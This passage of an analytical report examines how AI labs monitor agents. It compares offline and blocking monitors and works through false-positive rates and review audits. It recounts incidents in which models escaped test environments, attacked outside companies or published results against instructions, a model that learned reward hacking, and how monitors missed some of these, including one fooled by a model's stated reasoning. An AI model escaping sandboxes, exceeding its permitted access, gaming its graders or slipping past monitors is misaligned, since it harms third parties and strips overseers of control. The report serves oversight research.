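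GovAI asks companies to report five things: the share of outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, the time between an attack and its detection, and evidence that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Anthropic's August figures cover the first and, through the filter tests, part of the second. Outsiders would learn most from the time to detection. A company could measure it by inserting the same synthetic attacks into live traffic and timing the response, which would also test whether reviewers keep up at weekends.

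Some evidence about other companies exists but is not public. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers March to June and describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including how the companies monitored them. METR, which had access to non-public information, concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR did not report that any had done so.

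### Offline and blocking monitors, step by step

The monitoring described so far is mostly offline. Anthropic said on 31 August that, after the July incidents, it had built a classifier for its test environments that instead runs before an agent acts.

| Step | Offline monitor | Anthropic's blocking classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent chooses an action and carries it out | The agent chooses an action |
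| 2 | The system stores the step in a transcript | The classifier reads the proposed action before it runs |
| 3 | A monitor later reads all or some of the transcripts | If the agent is aggressively probing the environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly online, the classifier blocks the action |
| 4 | A filter removes likely false positives | The system ends the task |
| 5 | A person reads what remains and decides what to do | The system alerts a person |

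Other blocking monitors respond less drastically. Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an agent's actions in place of a user, refuses a single action, tells the agent why and lets it carry on. OpenAI has a monitor that can pause a session and notify the user. The company introduced it after an internal model, told to post its results only on Slack, spent an hour finding a hole in its closed-off environment and then published the results on GitHub. thezvi quotes the company's account and points out that the earlier safeguards had caught the behaviour only afterwards. An hour is long enough for a monitor to step in, provided it checks the run while it is still in progress.

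Dwell time is not very informative for a monitor that blocks actions, because it is zero for every action the monitor catches and can't be calculated for the ones it misses until somebody finds them some other way. A monitor that stops 95 of 100 bad actions and one that stops 20 of 100 would both have a median dwell time of zero. Distinguishing them requires the miss rate, which has to be measured by planting bad actions.

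The other figure to watch is how often the monitor stops harmless work. An offline false positive costs a reviewer a few minutes. If a blocking monitor ends the task, a false positive can throw away hours of an agent's work, and a long run gives it many chances to go wrong. For a harmless run of 1,000 actions, with errors that are independent of each other, the numbers are:

| False positives per action | Harmless runs wrongly ended |
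|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
| 1% | Nearly all |

If a monitor ends the run whenever it flags an action, even one that correctly allows 99.9% of harmless actions would end most long runs for no reason. Blocking only the flagged action avoids much of this problem, but it leaves a misbehaving agent free to try something else.

Real intrusions are so rare that even the monitoring in the top row produces mostly false alarms. Anthropic's July search found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs. If a classifier had wrongly ended 1% of those runs, staff would have received about 1,400 false alerts, or about 235 for each real one. Reading all the alerts would take about 470 hours at 20 minutes each.

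When the classifier wrongly ends a test, it also distorts the results. The runs most likely to be mistaken for an escape are probably those in which a capable model tries many approaches to a hard problem. If the classifier ends these runs more often than runs on easy problems, the company will underestimate the capabilities the test was meant to measure.

The 31 August post gives neither a false positive rate for the new classifier nor the number of tasks it has ended. Anthropic could estimate both by running the classifier on a sample of tests without letting it block anything, in environments the company has confirmed are sealed, and having people judge the actions it would have stopped.

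When a monitor blocks an action, someone still has to read the alert promptly, because ending the task stops one agent but leaves the fault that let it reach the internet in place for the next one. Four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company from the same faulty test. The useful interval to measure for a blocking monitor is therefore the time from the block until someone has repaired the environment or halted the other runs that use it.

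### Replaying the incidents

In September, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught three of the intrusions that Claude carried out during cybersecurity tests. It ran the stored transcripts through three kinds of monitors, as well as the new blocking monitors.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers from released models | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
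| Claude Code auto mode | 66% of actions refused | 55% of actions refused | 7% of actions refused |
| Offline monitor | Missed | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Flagged |

The cyber classifiers are meant to stop customers from using Claude for hacking, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. They would have ended all three runs long before any harm. They flagged each run within the first 7,000 tokens (a few thousand words), while the model was still reading its instructions, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. The 40% figure comes from a separate check in which Anthropic scored only the models' actions.

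Anthropic judges that auto mode would have stopped the attacks by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 but not reliably the one by the internal model. Auto mode asks the user to step in after three refusals in a row, which helps to explain the difference. If refusals fell at random, three in a row would come after about seven actions at a 66% refusal rate and about 11 at 55%. At 7%, it would take about 3,100 actions, more than twice the length of the internal model's run. Refusals are likely to cluster, so the real numbers would differ, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion should hold. A test that runs unattended may also have no user to step in.

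The cyber classifiers and auto mode do not run during cybersecurity tests because they flag too much, which makes their success in the replay less impressive. A classifier triggered by the instructions for a hacking exercise would have a miss rate of zero, but it would also wrongly end almost every exercise in which Claude attacked only its intended target. Anthropic ran the comparison to learn whether these safeguards would have stopped the same behaviour elsewhere, and for that purpose the result is encouraging.

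The offline monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the activity as permitted based on the model's stated reasoning. It would have flagged the other two, though it probably caught the internal model only because that model's transcript identified the harm. The replay gave the monitor every transcript, whereas in ordinary use an intrusion has to be in the sample, pass the filter and be among the 50 or so runs that people read that week. The detection rate in ordinary use would therefore be lower than two out of three.

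Anthropic says its new blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably, but gives no percentage. The company built the monitors after the July incidents, with those incidents in mind, so they were likely to do well on them. A fairer test would use incidents the developers had not seen. The January intrusion, which Anthropic found in August, could have provided such a test, but the published results for the cyber classifiers and auto mode cover only the first three incidents.

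OpenAI ran a similar replay after pausing the model that published its results on GitHub. It put the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, according to the passage thezvi quotes, which gives no counts. OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command that kills every process it has permission to kill, and a time limit happened to contain the damage. Judging severity by outcome can make a monitor look better than it is, because the same command might have done much more harm on another machine.

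### Flags that reviewers wrongly dismissed

A person can misjudge an alert that a monitor was right to raise. The best-documented example at a laboratory comes from Anthropic's training environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model for success. A badly built environment can reward cheating. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag environments with such flaws, and a person then decides whether each flag is valid.

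Anthropic wrote in its 31 August post that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them and filter out or fix their problems. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month to rebuild the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training too long. It has not published how many flags reviewers dismissed, how many of those dismissals were wrong or how long the flawed environments stayed in use.

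Wrongly dismissing a flag can have lasting effects because the model learns from the flawed task. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs that the model had learned to please its graders rather than do the work. The longer a valid flag stays dismissed, the more flawed training the company has to discard or accept. To test how severe the effects could be, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its closed-off environment and attacked outside systems, which the company's released models did not do to the same degree. Because the experiment concentrated the flaws, it doesn't show that a few wrong dismissals would have this effect.

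Alert coverage counts every wrong dismissal as a success, because it measures only whether somebody investigated the flag and recorded a decision. Suppose monitors raise 1,000 flags, of which 400 are valid. If reviewers accept 300 of the valid flags and dismiss the other 100 along with all 600 false ones, alert coverage is 100%. The average time to a decision may look good too, since dismissing a flag is usually quicker than fixing an environment.

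The wrong dismissals also make the monitor look less accurate than it is. In the example, 60% of its flags are false, but reviewers rejected 70%. A manager who sees the 70% figure may decide that the monitor flags too much and lower its sensitivity, so it misses more flaws. Reviewers who have seen mostly false alarms may also dismiss later flags more readily, which raises the recorded rejection rate further.

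An audit can break this cycle by having a second reviewer re-examine a random sample of dismissed flags. If the auditor checks 100 of the 700 dismissals and finds 14 valid flags, the company can be 95% confident that between about 9% and 22% of all the dismissals were wrong, or roughly 60 to 155 flags. The central estimate of 98 wrongly dismissed flags, combined with the 300 accepted ones, implies that reviewers were rejecting about a quarter of all valid flags, which the coverage figure would not have shown.

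Sampling works much better here than it does for an ordinary security team's closed alerts, because real attacks are rare while flawed training environments appear to be common. Anthropic flagged 10% of environments during its freeze, so a modest sample should contain several wrong dismissals if reviewers make them regularly.

Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects its monitoring team to work more closely with the people who own the environments. Owners know best how a task is supposed to work and can explain behaviour that puzzles an outsider, but they may also want to keep their environment in the training run. It seems sensible to let them give evidence about a flag and have somebody else decide whether to dismiss it.

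Audits also need to be frequent enough to change the outcome. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's staff investigated the alert about agents scanning its research network and let the test continue. If a second person had reviewed that week's decisions by 4 July and disagreed, OpenAI could have stopped the test a week before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. With a quarterly audit, that disagreement would have come too late to help.
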